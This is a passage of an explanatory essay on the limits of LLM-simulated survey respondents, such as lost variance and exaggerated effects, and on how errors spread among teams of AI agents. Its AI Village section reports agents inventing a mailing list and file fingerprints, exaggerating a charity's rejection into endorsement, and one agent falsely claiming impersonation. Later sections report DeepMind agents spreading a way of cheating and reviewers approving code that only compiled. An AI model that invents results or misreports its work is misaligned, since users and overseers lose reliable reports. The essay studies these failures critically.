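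Panda and Reddie conclude that games played only by models provide information about models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson agree but consider the models worth studying because leaders will probably rely on the models' advice. They suggest calibrating the models against human players, the mathematical solutions of simple games, and historical crises. However, a model is most likely to recite memorized text when the crisis is historical, and history contains no example of leaders deciding what to do after a nuclear exchange has begun.

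## Simulated people who are too alike

Members of the simulated teams in the Taiwan war game rarely disagreed, and simulated survey respondents are also too alike. Even if a researcher gives a model a thousand personas (descriptions of the people it should act as), its answers will be more alike than those of a thousand real people.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close its market street to cars, and a model then answers as each resident.

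| Answer | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly against) | 30 | 0 |
| 2 (against) | 10 | 10 |
| 3 (neutral) | 20 | 80 |
| 4 (for) | 10 | 10 |
| 5 (strongly for) | 30 | 0 |

Both groups average exactly 3, but the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, is 1.61 for the real residents and 0.45 for the simulated ones. A council that saw only the simulation would expect residents to be indifferent, even though 60 of the 100 real residents feel strongly. The simulation has lost much of the population's heterogeneity, the differences between its members.

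In a 2024 paper, Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 take on the personas of 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

This can ruin a study that relies on the simulated answers for its planning. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Americans have come to prefer their own party to the other by a wider margin than in 2012. For a 99% chance of detecting a change, the number of people to interview is roughly

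n = 18.4 × (standard deviation / size of change)²

In the real survey, the margin had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4, so a researcher would need about 300 people to detect the change. GPT-3.5's answers showed a change of 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. From these figures, Bisbee and colleagues calculated that 33 people would seem to be enough. With only 33 real people, a study would have about a 30% chance of detecting the real change.

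### Why a persona drifts towards a typical answer

If 60% of the people who fit a description would accept an offer, a model's prediction error is lowest when it gives "accept" a probability of 60%, so training on text does not in itself reward giving everyone the same answer. But if the researcher always takes the model's most likely answer, every simulated person accepts. The training text is also a poor sample of people, because it contains many general remarks about what farmers or students think and few records of what each farmer or student answered.

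Thin descriptions make this worse. The variance of a population's answers (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

A persona that lists only age, sex, education and income describes a group of people who share those traits. If the model gives each persona its group's typical answer, the simulated answers vary only between groups. When these traits account for 10% of the total variance in real answers, the simulated standard deviation is √0.1, or about 32%, of the real one. A longer list of traits helps only if the added traits are related to the answer.

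Post-training can narrow the range further. When developers train a model on people's ratings, they usually reward highly rated answers and penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds between two answers change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A model might initially give a moderate answer and a blunt answer equally often. If raters slightly prefer the moderate one, with d = 0.2 and β = 0.1, its share rises from 50% to 88%, and every person the model simulates then tends strongly toward moderate answers.

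It is unclear how much post-training contributes to this sameness in practice. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, avoided post-trained models because earlier work had found that they tend to lose variance. But Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 from different stages of post-training and found no general trend in how accurately they simulated people. Both findings can be true, since a model may lose variance without its average error changing much.

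### Players without human limits

A simulated person can also be too capable. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while a model can copy hundreds from its context window. GPT-5 showed almost no curse of knowledge, and Qwen3-4B showed little loss aversion. An economist would learn little about how people cope with a confusing tariff from simulated customers who always understand it.

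The 11–20 money request game seems a good test for such excess ability, because it measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012, *The 11–20 Money Request Game*).

The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each number below 20 represents one more step of reasoning, although a player may also arrive at it by guessing.

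If both players reason perfectly, neither can always ask for the same number, because the other could undercut it. In equilibrium they choose at random, with probabilities that make every number they use equally profitable. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. In the same way, the chance of 19 must be 10%, and so on down. The last column of the table shows what each request would earn on average against the 108 economics students in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment.

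| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Average payoff against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

Most students stopped after one to three steps. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues had eight models play the game 1,000 times each. The models dated from early 2024 or before, and the strongest were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5's choices varied more than people's, but the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. These models thought fewer steps ahead than the students, and a player who asked for 19 would have earned almost 3 shekels less against those students than one who asked for 17.

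This experiment is therefore evidence that the models' answers vary less than people's, but it doesn't show that the models reason more deeply. In the older game of guessing two-thirds of the average, models had reasoned at least as deeply as people. Gao and colleagues suspect that memory partly explains the difference, so the apparent strategic depth in the more famous game may be recitation. When asked to reproduce the rules, the models got those of the guessing game right 75 to 100% of the time and those of the 11–20 game almost never.

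Gao and colleagues collected answers from 143 more people and put their age, income, religion and other traits into the prompts, but these personas made the models' answers no more varied and no closer to human ones. Other details of the prompt did matter. GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English under the same rules, so a researcher who chose a language for convenience would have changed the result without knowing it.

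### Do larger models simulate people better?

If these faults came only from a lack of general ability, they would shrink as models grew. Ziems and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with three tasks:

- **Opinions.** The model predicts how a group answers questions from the World Values Survey. Seven traits define each group, including country, age, education and religiosity.
- **Behaviour.** The model predicts people's next choices in Psych-101, a large collection of psychological experiments. Almost half of these are bandit problems.
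- **Life courses.** The model sees a person's earlier answers in a long-running American survey that began in 1986, and predicts an answer from 2019.

They first used 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. All had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of web text, so that the main difference was the amount of computation used in training. It ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. The fitted equation is

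log(L) ≈ β log(C) + α

where L is the loss (how badly the model's probabilities fit people's answers), C is the computation, and α and β are constants. A slope β of −0.25, for example, means that ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56. Among the models with the best size for their budget, the line accounted for 97% of the variation in loss for behaviour, 88% for life courses and 85% for opinions. Simulation therefore improved steadily with scale, although nobody had trained these models to simulate people.

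A lower loss is useful only if the predictions become noticeably better, so to estimate the improvement, the researchers tested 35 larger open models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. General ability, measured by standard benchmarks, explained 60% of the differences in how well these models simulated Canadians but only 6% for Pakistanis. The relation was generally stronger for countries whose cities appeared more often in the training text.

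Some of the forecasts are more optimistic than the equation allows. For Myanmar, where the best model's loss was 0.48, Ziems and colleagues estimate that the loss would approach zero with 83 times the computation. That estimate assumes that the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of computation. In their equation, the logarithm of the loss falls linearly instead, so a slope of −0.25 would reduce the loss only to about 0.16. Models improve slowly at forecasting life courses. The best model was right 65% of the time, and another five percentage points would take more than a thousand times the computation.

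In the behavioural experiments, the four tasks that improved most reliably with scale were all bandit problems where each option has its own stable payoff. On one of them, about 40 times as much computation should raise accuracy from 72% to 90%. But scale is not expected to help with at least a third of the experiments. In one of these, rewards are correlated, so the payoff of one option is a clue to the payoffs of others, as when a baker who likes a mill's rye flour expects its wheat flour to be good too. Larger models did not get better at predicting how people use such clues. They also did not match people's aversion to risk more closely, possibly because a person's willingness to take risks can change from day to day.

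To test whether the models only lacked examples, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and compared the sizes again on five of the weakest tasks. Larger models did significantly better on only one, which concerns how patiently people wait for rewards. They did not on the other four, including the tasks on risk and correlated rewards, although the same training produced clear gains with size on two comparison tasks. These results compare fine-tuned models of different sizes, so they don't rule out that fine-tuning helps on the four tasks.

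The results cover base models, which have had no post-training, and multiple-choice questions that one model answers alone. Most simulations use post-trained assistants in open conversation, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in the study. Steady improvement in base models therefore doesn't guarantee that the next commercial model will be a better stand-in for people.

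### Beliefs without a starting point

Many simulations need people who change their minds. Pohl and colleagues studied one step of this process with 391 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again. They did this for three topics: a basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six models then simulated each participant from a persona that included demographic and personality data, familiarity with the topic and, in the main experiment, the participant's real first rating.

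| Model | Average difference (people minus model) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's answers leaned detectably in one direction, but opposite errors cancel in the first column. GPT-5 Mini has the smallest average difference, yet it missed individual answers by an average of 0.82 points on a scale with a range of four points. The starting position also predicts much of the final answer, since people often kept the view they began with.

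The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were were almost uncorrelated with the participants' rankings. The participants also disagreed with one another about the comments, whereas a model tended to rank the same ones highly whichever persona it had.

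When the models had to supply the first answers themselves, all six failed to match people. They produced too few strong opinions at first, and their second answers also differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographic and personality data from the personas of three models made no consistent difference, which fits the finding that those traits had hardly any measurable effect on how the participants changed their minds.

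*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in twelve open models that simulated 341 people in a study of political beliefs. The correlation between a model's first answers and those of the people it simulated was never above 0.31. Most models without a reasoning mode favoured the middle of the scale, but the reasoning models favoured strong disagreement.

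A researcher can ask real people for their starting positions, but those answers supply only the first round. In the second round, the simulated people start from beliefs that the model produced. Pohl and colleagues call the likely result simulation drift, in which each round starts further from anything real people believe. They did not measure this drift over several rounds. If it occurs, it could also change the outcome for the whole simulated group.

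### Two-hour interviews

The most promising remedy for thin descriptions is to give the model much more detail about each person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), by several of the Smallville researchers, tests this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. A model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's latest version, then received each transcript and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later.

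| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic persona was hardly better than giving everybody the most common answer. In an often-quoted result from the policy brief *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2025), simulated people matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers. By that measure, the most common answer alone scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, so it is fairer to measure the improvement from there. The interview closes half of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, and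 the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds, which is still a large gain.

Interviews and survey answers together also removed 57% of the shortfall in variance that demographic personas had left, and 46% of the exaggeration of experimental effects. Too little variance can itself exaggerate effects, because researchers often express them in standard deviations. If a message shifts opinion by 0.2 points, the effect is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.4 when simulated people have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

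Basing simulations on interviews and surveys did not give them the human limits they lacked. In five games played for real money, these simulations had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. The simulated players still chose closer to the highest-earning option than people did. A life story may reveal little about how someone divides money with a stranger. Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' answers raised survey accuracy to 75.2%, but did not make its play in these games more human either.

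### Training on human choices

Another approach is to train a model on what people did, including their mistakes. The best-known example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the experiments in Psych-101. In principle this addresses both faults, since the data reflect people's limits as well as their differences.

Critics question whether Centaur has learned how people think or only how they answered in familiar experiments. When Gao and colleagues gave it the 11–20 game, its choices varied but did not follow the human pattern. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices and explanations from the original experiment, and its answers became statistically indistinguishable from the students'. But a model trained on the students' answers can repeat them, and a researcher who already has those answers does not need the simulation. Ziems and colleagues also cite a 2025 criticism by Bowers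 and colleagues that language models often violate the limits of human cognition.

Some of the learning does carry over to new cases. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model called Socrates, which its developers fine-tuned on individual answers from many social science experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predicted answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model it was built from. So the failure on one game doesn't show that training on human choices cannot generalise, but each new kind of decision needs to be tested separately.

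### Good rankings and exaggerated effects

A simulation does not have to reproduce every person to be useful, because often a researcher wants to know only which of several messages works best. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) suggests using simulated people to pilot large policy changes and to explore what might have happened under other circumstances.

Models can simulate people well enough to predict the results of experiments. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments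 Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues). It remained high for studies that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, so recitation of published results cannot explain it.

Simulations can also match people this closely in games. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a public goods game in which a leader contributes first. The simulation suggested that followers respond mainly to how much the leader gives. Across versions of the game, results from an experiment with 120 people correlated with the simulated results at 0.915. However, both studies compare averages between conditions, and a simulation can rank those averages correctly even if all the simulated people in a condition behave alike.

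Predictions can also correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would be 1. According to the economist Bickley, the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on such a prediction would recruit a quarter of the people needed. The predicted ranking of the messages would still help the researcher decide which ones to test.

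## How one agent's error reaches other agents

Suppose the bakery now has three agents, one for buying, one for sales and one for planning. The buying agent orders flour, gets an automatic receipt from the mill, and writes in the agents' group chat that the mill has confirmed delivery for Thursday. The sales agent takes this as a fact and accepts a large wedding order for Friday. The planning agent enters "flour confirmed" in the shared calendar. By Wednesday the receipt has dropped out of the buying agent's context window. The buying agent finds the calendar entry and reports that it has verified the delivery, even though the entry is based on its own message and is not independent confirmation.

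### A simple model of spread

A model borrowed from the study of epidemics shows what determines how far such an error travels. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that k other agents read each error, that each reader accepts it with probability a, and that nobody corrects an accepted error before the reader passes it on with probability u. One affected agent then affects, on average,

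R = k · a · u

others. If R is below 1, each round of spreading is smaller than the one before, and the expected number of affected agents, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

When each agent has four readers (k = 4) who each accept 30% of errors (a = 0.3), how far an error spreads depends on how many accepted errors stay uncorrected. If 70% do, R is 0.84 and an error affects 6.25 agents on average. At 80%, R is 0.96 and the average rises to 25. At 90%, R is 1.08 and the average has no limit, although many errors would still die out by chance.

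Real groups differ from the model in several ways. Agents who share a chat all read the same messages, so an error soon has no new agents to reach. An agent may doubt a claim from one colleague but accept it from three, so a rises as the error spreads. Stored notes expose an agent to the error again after someone has corrected it.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to accept or reject a claim together. This doesn't change R, but it makes it more likely that either all of them accept an error or none do. If the four readers decide independently, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of them accepts the error. If they always decide alike, that chance is 70%, and in the other 30% of cases all four accept it.

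### A mailing list that never existed

The AI Village, run by the research project AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. In May and June 2025, four of these agents were organising an event for 100 people in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file. It made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story the agents planned to present, and having a file name made the invented list look more real.

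All four agents spent four days searching for the contact list, though people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents themselves and the help desk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a model summarised, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that were not there. It also quotes an organiser telling the agents that one of them had probably invented the lost sign-ups and that they had all then saved the claim to memory.

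In terms of the model, o3 had three readers, all three accepted the claim, and corrections hardly worked. The error stopped at four agents because there were no others to reach. The design of the agents' memory probably made correction harder. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) explains that a Village agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it gets too long. The summaries tend to keep conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. The harness puts the file into the prompt at the start of each session, so a correction in the chat has to outweigh a note that the agent sees again every session.

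The group spent more than eight hours on the search, Tekofsky estimates in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading invented information. GPT-5.2 had not invented resources in this way by the end of 2025. Tekofsky cautions that the Village has only one copy of each model, with one history, so it can show what may happen but not how often.

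A claim can become more exaggerated as agents repeat it. In 2025, Claude agents in the AI Village promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, Claude Opus 4.1 came to describe it as a tool that Heifer had validated and was "deploying globally". Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and the claim of validation. Faulty reasoning may not be the only cause, because the exaggeration also helped the agents promote their tool.

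### An error that returns to its source

Newer models have treated the effects of their own claims as confirmation, as the agent does in the last step of the bakery example. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money on the prediction market site Manifold, and someone broke into its account the day before the loan was due. GLM-5.2, whose task was to look after the other agents' well-being, read messages from users who wanted the loan repaid. It warned the group of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign", and other agents adopted this description.

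Claude Opus 4.5 had itself passed on a request that Opus 4.6 send all its play money to the lender. The next day, Opus 4.5 found its own message, saw that it did not fit the story of a campaign, and concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this claim as another instance of the pattern it had reported. This reconstruction comes from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, in which a spectator, floomf2653, links to time-stamped recordings. Some of the pressure on Opus 4.6 was probably hostile, so GLM-5.2's warning had some basis. But GLM-5.2 mistakenly counted every later message as more evidence for the warning, including Opus 4.5's false claim of impersonation, which the warning had helped to cause.

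### When to give in to a majority

An agent that changes its answer because others disagree is not always wrong to do so. Suppose that three agents answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One agent arrives at yes and then learns that the other two arrived at no. Its own work gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of yes, and each of the others gives odds of 4 to 1 against:

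4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4

The answer "yes" now has a 20% chance of being right, so the agent should switch. But if one of the two agents that disagree copied the other, only one independent answer counts against "yes". The odds are then 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the agent should be undecided. Conformity becomes a reasoning error when an agent counts copies as separate evidence, and agents in a group chat can seldom tell which answers are copies.

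Language models often give in to other agents when they should not. In a 2025 experiment, Weng and colleagues found that models abandoned correct answers they had given on their own after other agents in the group gave a wrong one. The same year, Wynn and colleagues had three small or old models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, debate questions over several rounds. Accuracy could fall during a debate even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because agents moved from correct to incorrect answers more readily than they challenged another agent's faulty reasoning.

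A debate can lower accuracy even if it corrects a wrong answer far more often than it spoils a right one. Let c be the share of correct answers before the debate, f the chance that the debate turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and g the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Then

accuracy afterwards = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)g

With f = 0.15 and g = 0.4, a group that starts at 40% rises to 58%, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 76% because it has more correct answers to lose. Better models may have a smaller f, so debate doesn't necessarily harm them.

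Agents can also lose good information without a formal debate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting questions on which teams of agents went wrong. In one team, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. A third team sought consensus and drifted to the midpoint of its forecasts. These are single cases, but they show that these errors depend on the team's procedure as well as the model.

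Whether agents accept a claim also depends on who makes it. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) found that agents favour others who share their beliefs, and that this helps misinformation spread. A false claim may therefore travel further when it comes from an agent whose beliefs the others share.

### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) studied failures in teams more generally, using records from seven frameworks, which are programs for building teams of agents. Experts read a first set of records and defined 14 types of failure, with high agreement between annotators. The full collection has 1,642 records, mostly from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

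| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, missing or incorrect checks |

Only some of these failures involve errors that pass from one agent to another. An agent working alone can also repeat steps it has finished. The most common failure classed as misalignment between agents, at 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between a single agent's reasoning and its action, which is the knowing–doing gap. Agents ignored another agent's input in 1.9% of cases. Failures of checking are closest to u in the spread model, because they let an existing error through.

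Many of the checks were superficial. For example, agents in ChatDev, a simulated software company, approved a chess program because its code compiled, even though the program did not follow the rules of chess. With the same underlying model, better descriptions of each agent's role raised ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a larger redesign raised it by 15.6 points. In the redesign, work went back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the reviewers' objections had been met. The redesigned team still failed more than half of the tasks.

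A failure's frequency is a poor guide to the harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Repeated steps were common in both successful and failed runs, but failures of checking strongly predicted that a run would fail. Hard tasks may cause both poor checks and failed runs, but the correlation suggests that developers should look at the checks before the repetitions.

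### What a seventeenfold amplification means

Whether an error gets checked depends partly on how a team is organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

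In independent teams, agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In peer teams, the agents debate. In coordinated teams, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. Hybrid teams have a lead agent and also let the others exchange messages.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Average turns | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
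| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peer | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinated | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

It would be easy to read the last column as showing that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. That is impossible here. One agent fails 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Trace-level amplification instead estimates how much extra work results from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produce. The fourth column follows the paper's other measure:

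task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The values in the table come from the overall success rates. Kim, Gu and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than those rates imply. In their statistical analysis of success, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own. The figure of 17.2 cannot measure how errors spread between agents, because the members of an independent team never read each other's messages and their errors reach the final answer directly.

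In the study, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams where a lead agent or peers checked the work, but rose by 4.6% in independent teams. If a check removed 22.7% of errors before agents passed them on, u in the spread model would fall from 0.8 to 0.62, and the expected number of affected agents would fall from 25 to about 4. The study did not measure errors in messages, so this calculation only illustrates how much a modest check can reduce spread when R is close to 1.

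Checking uses up turns, however, and the benefit depends on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, a lead agent raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft planning tasks, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. One agent could look up a recipe, arrange the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. The team instead assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. The Minecraft losses come from dividing a task that has to be done in order, not from false statements.

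Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. This fits the pattern in debate, where a good starting answer leaves less room for improvement. The best agents of late 2026 are well above that level on many tasks, so using them in a team needs a better justification than raising the average score.

### Different models with the same blind spots

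A checker model from another company may miss the first model's errors, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

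Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. Such mistakes would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models. But the pattern also appeared in ratings of job applications, where the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings instead of a fixed key.

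Suppose that whenever the first model is wrong, the second is wrong half the time, because hard questions are hard for both. If the second model picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will confirm 30% of the first model's errors. If it picked among the wrong answers at random, it would confirm only 17%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

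Using models from different companies may therefore help less than one would expect from the number of companies. Kim, Gu and colleagues ran a small test of mixed-model teams on web searches. Teams of peers gained an average of 2 percentage points, mostly because of the stronger model in each team. Teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

### When a second agent helps

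A second agent helps most when it examines evidence that the first agent did not write. In the bakery, the planning agent should open the mill's email instead of rereading the chat. The Village agents also had such evidence, in the sign-up form for their event. The group spent days searching for 93 guests who did not exist. Then, two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 opened the form and found that eight people had signed up.

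Agents also have to check the right evidence. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a check in the Village that replaced a true belief with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 had replied to a comment Davis had left on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched its own blog for the comment, did not find it and announced a "false completion". Opus 4.5 noted that the comment would have been on Opus's blog, but then misread the page and concluded that it had never replied. It published a post about its supposed hallucination before a reader pointed out that the reply existed. A link in the original message would have sent Sonnet to the right page.

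An agent that checks others' work must also be able to stop errors from spreading. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematics, in which a way of cheating spread through a shared library. Some agents objected but had no tools to stop it. Cheating is a problem of goals rather than reasoning, but a false result could have spread through the library in the same way. ChatDev improved when unfinished work had to go back for revision, but the redesign also changed other things, so the power to send work back may not fully explain the gain.

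Restricting what each agent can read would lower k, but it would also block true statements. When Village agents competed to win as many games as possible, they announced which games they were beating, and others who switched to those games scored higher than they would have alone. A better rule for the bakery might leave the chat open but require a check before costly actions. The sales agent could read that the flour was confirmed, but the harness would hold the wedding order until the planning agent had opened the mill's email. Sonnet's mistake suggests that the planning agent should be able to delay the order but not delete the record of the delivery.

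## How individual failures change the fate of a simulated society

One agent's false claim can mislead another only if a message passes it on, but agents that run on the same model can all make the same mistake without communicating. Individual errors cancel out only if they point in different directions, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox and the average comes close to the truth. Researchers who simulate large groups often expect this to happen, but it doesn't when the agents share an error. Even when errors point in different directions, a group can reach a wrong result once its members react to each other.

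### A thousand agents that count as five

Suppose a town wants to know how long its residents would wait before leaving during a flood. It asks 1,000 simulated residents, and the errors in their answers have a standard deviation σ of 10 hours. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average of N answers is σ²/N, so the average is typically wrong by 10/√1,000 hours, or about 20 minutes.

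If every pair of errors has a correlation r, the variance is larger:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Independent agents would produce the same variance if their number were

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 1,000 and r = 0.2, the effective number of agents is 1,000 / 200.8, or about 5, and the average is typically wrong by four and a half hours. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5.

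Shared bias is a separate problem, and adding agents does not reduce it, just as repeating a war game does not. If the model makes residents leave three hours too early on average, the group's average is three hours too early at any N, even when r is zero. A researcher may detect correlated errors by changing the wording of the prompt and seeing all the answers move together, but this test does not reveal a bias that is in the same direction every time.

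### One person in a crowd of a hundred

The formula applies to averages, but what happens to a group often depends on its unusual members. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, then the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

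If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first person still starts, but everybody else needs to see at least two rioters and sees only one, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey would not detect the difference between the two crowds.

A simulation that gives everyone nearly the average threshold changes the outcome just as much. Suppose half the simulated crowd has a threshold of 49 and the other half 50. The average is again 49.5, but nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts rioting, whereas everyone in the original crowd rioted.

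A smaller loss of variety can be enough to change the outcome. Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Nearly everyone ends up rioting when the standard deviation is 13, but the riot stops at about four people when it is 12. Simulated survey respondents often lose far more variety than that, because thin personas and post-training pull them towards a typical answer.

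The same reasoning applies to people leaving a flooded town. A planner who simulated the town with typical residents would see nobody leave and might order buses for a forced evacuation, although the real residents would have followed each other out. The simulation can also show too many people leaving. If a siren persuades 49 simulated residents to leave, all the others follow at once, but if it persuades only 48, no one else leaves. Making people too alike can therefore produce too much action as well as too little, because it removes both the people who start things and those who hold out.

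### A bias that no single agent has

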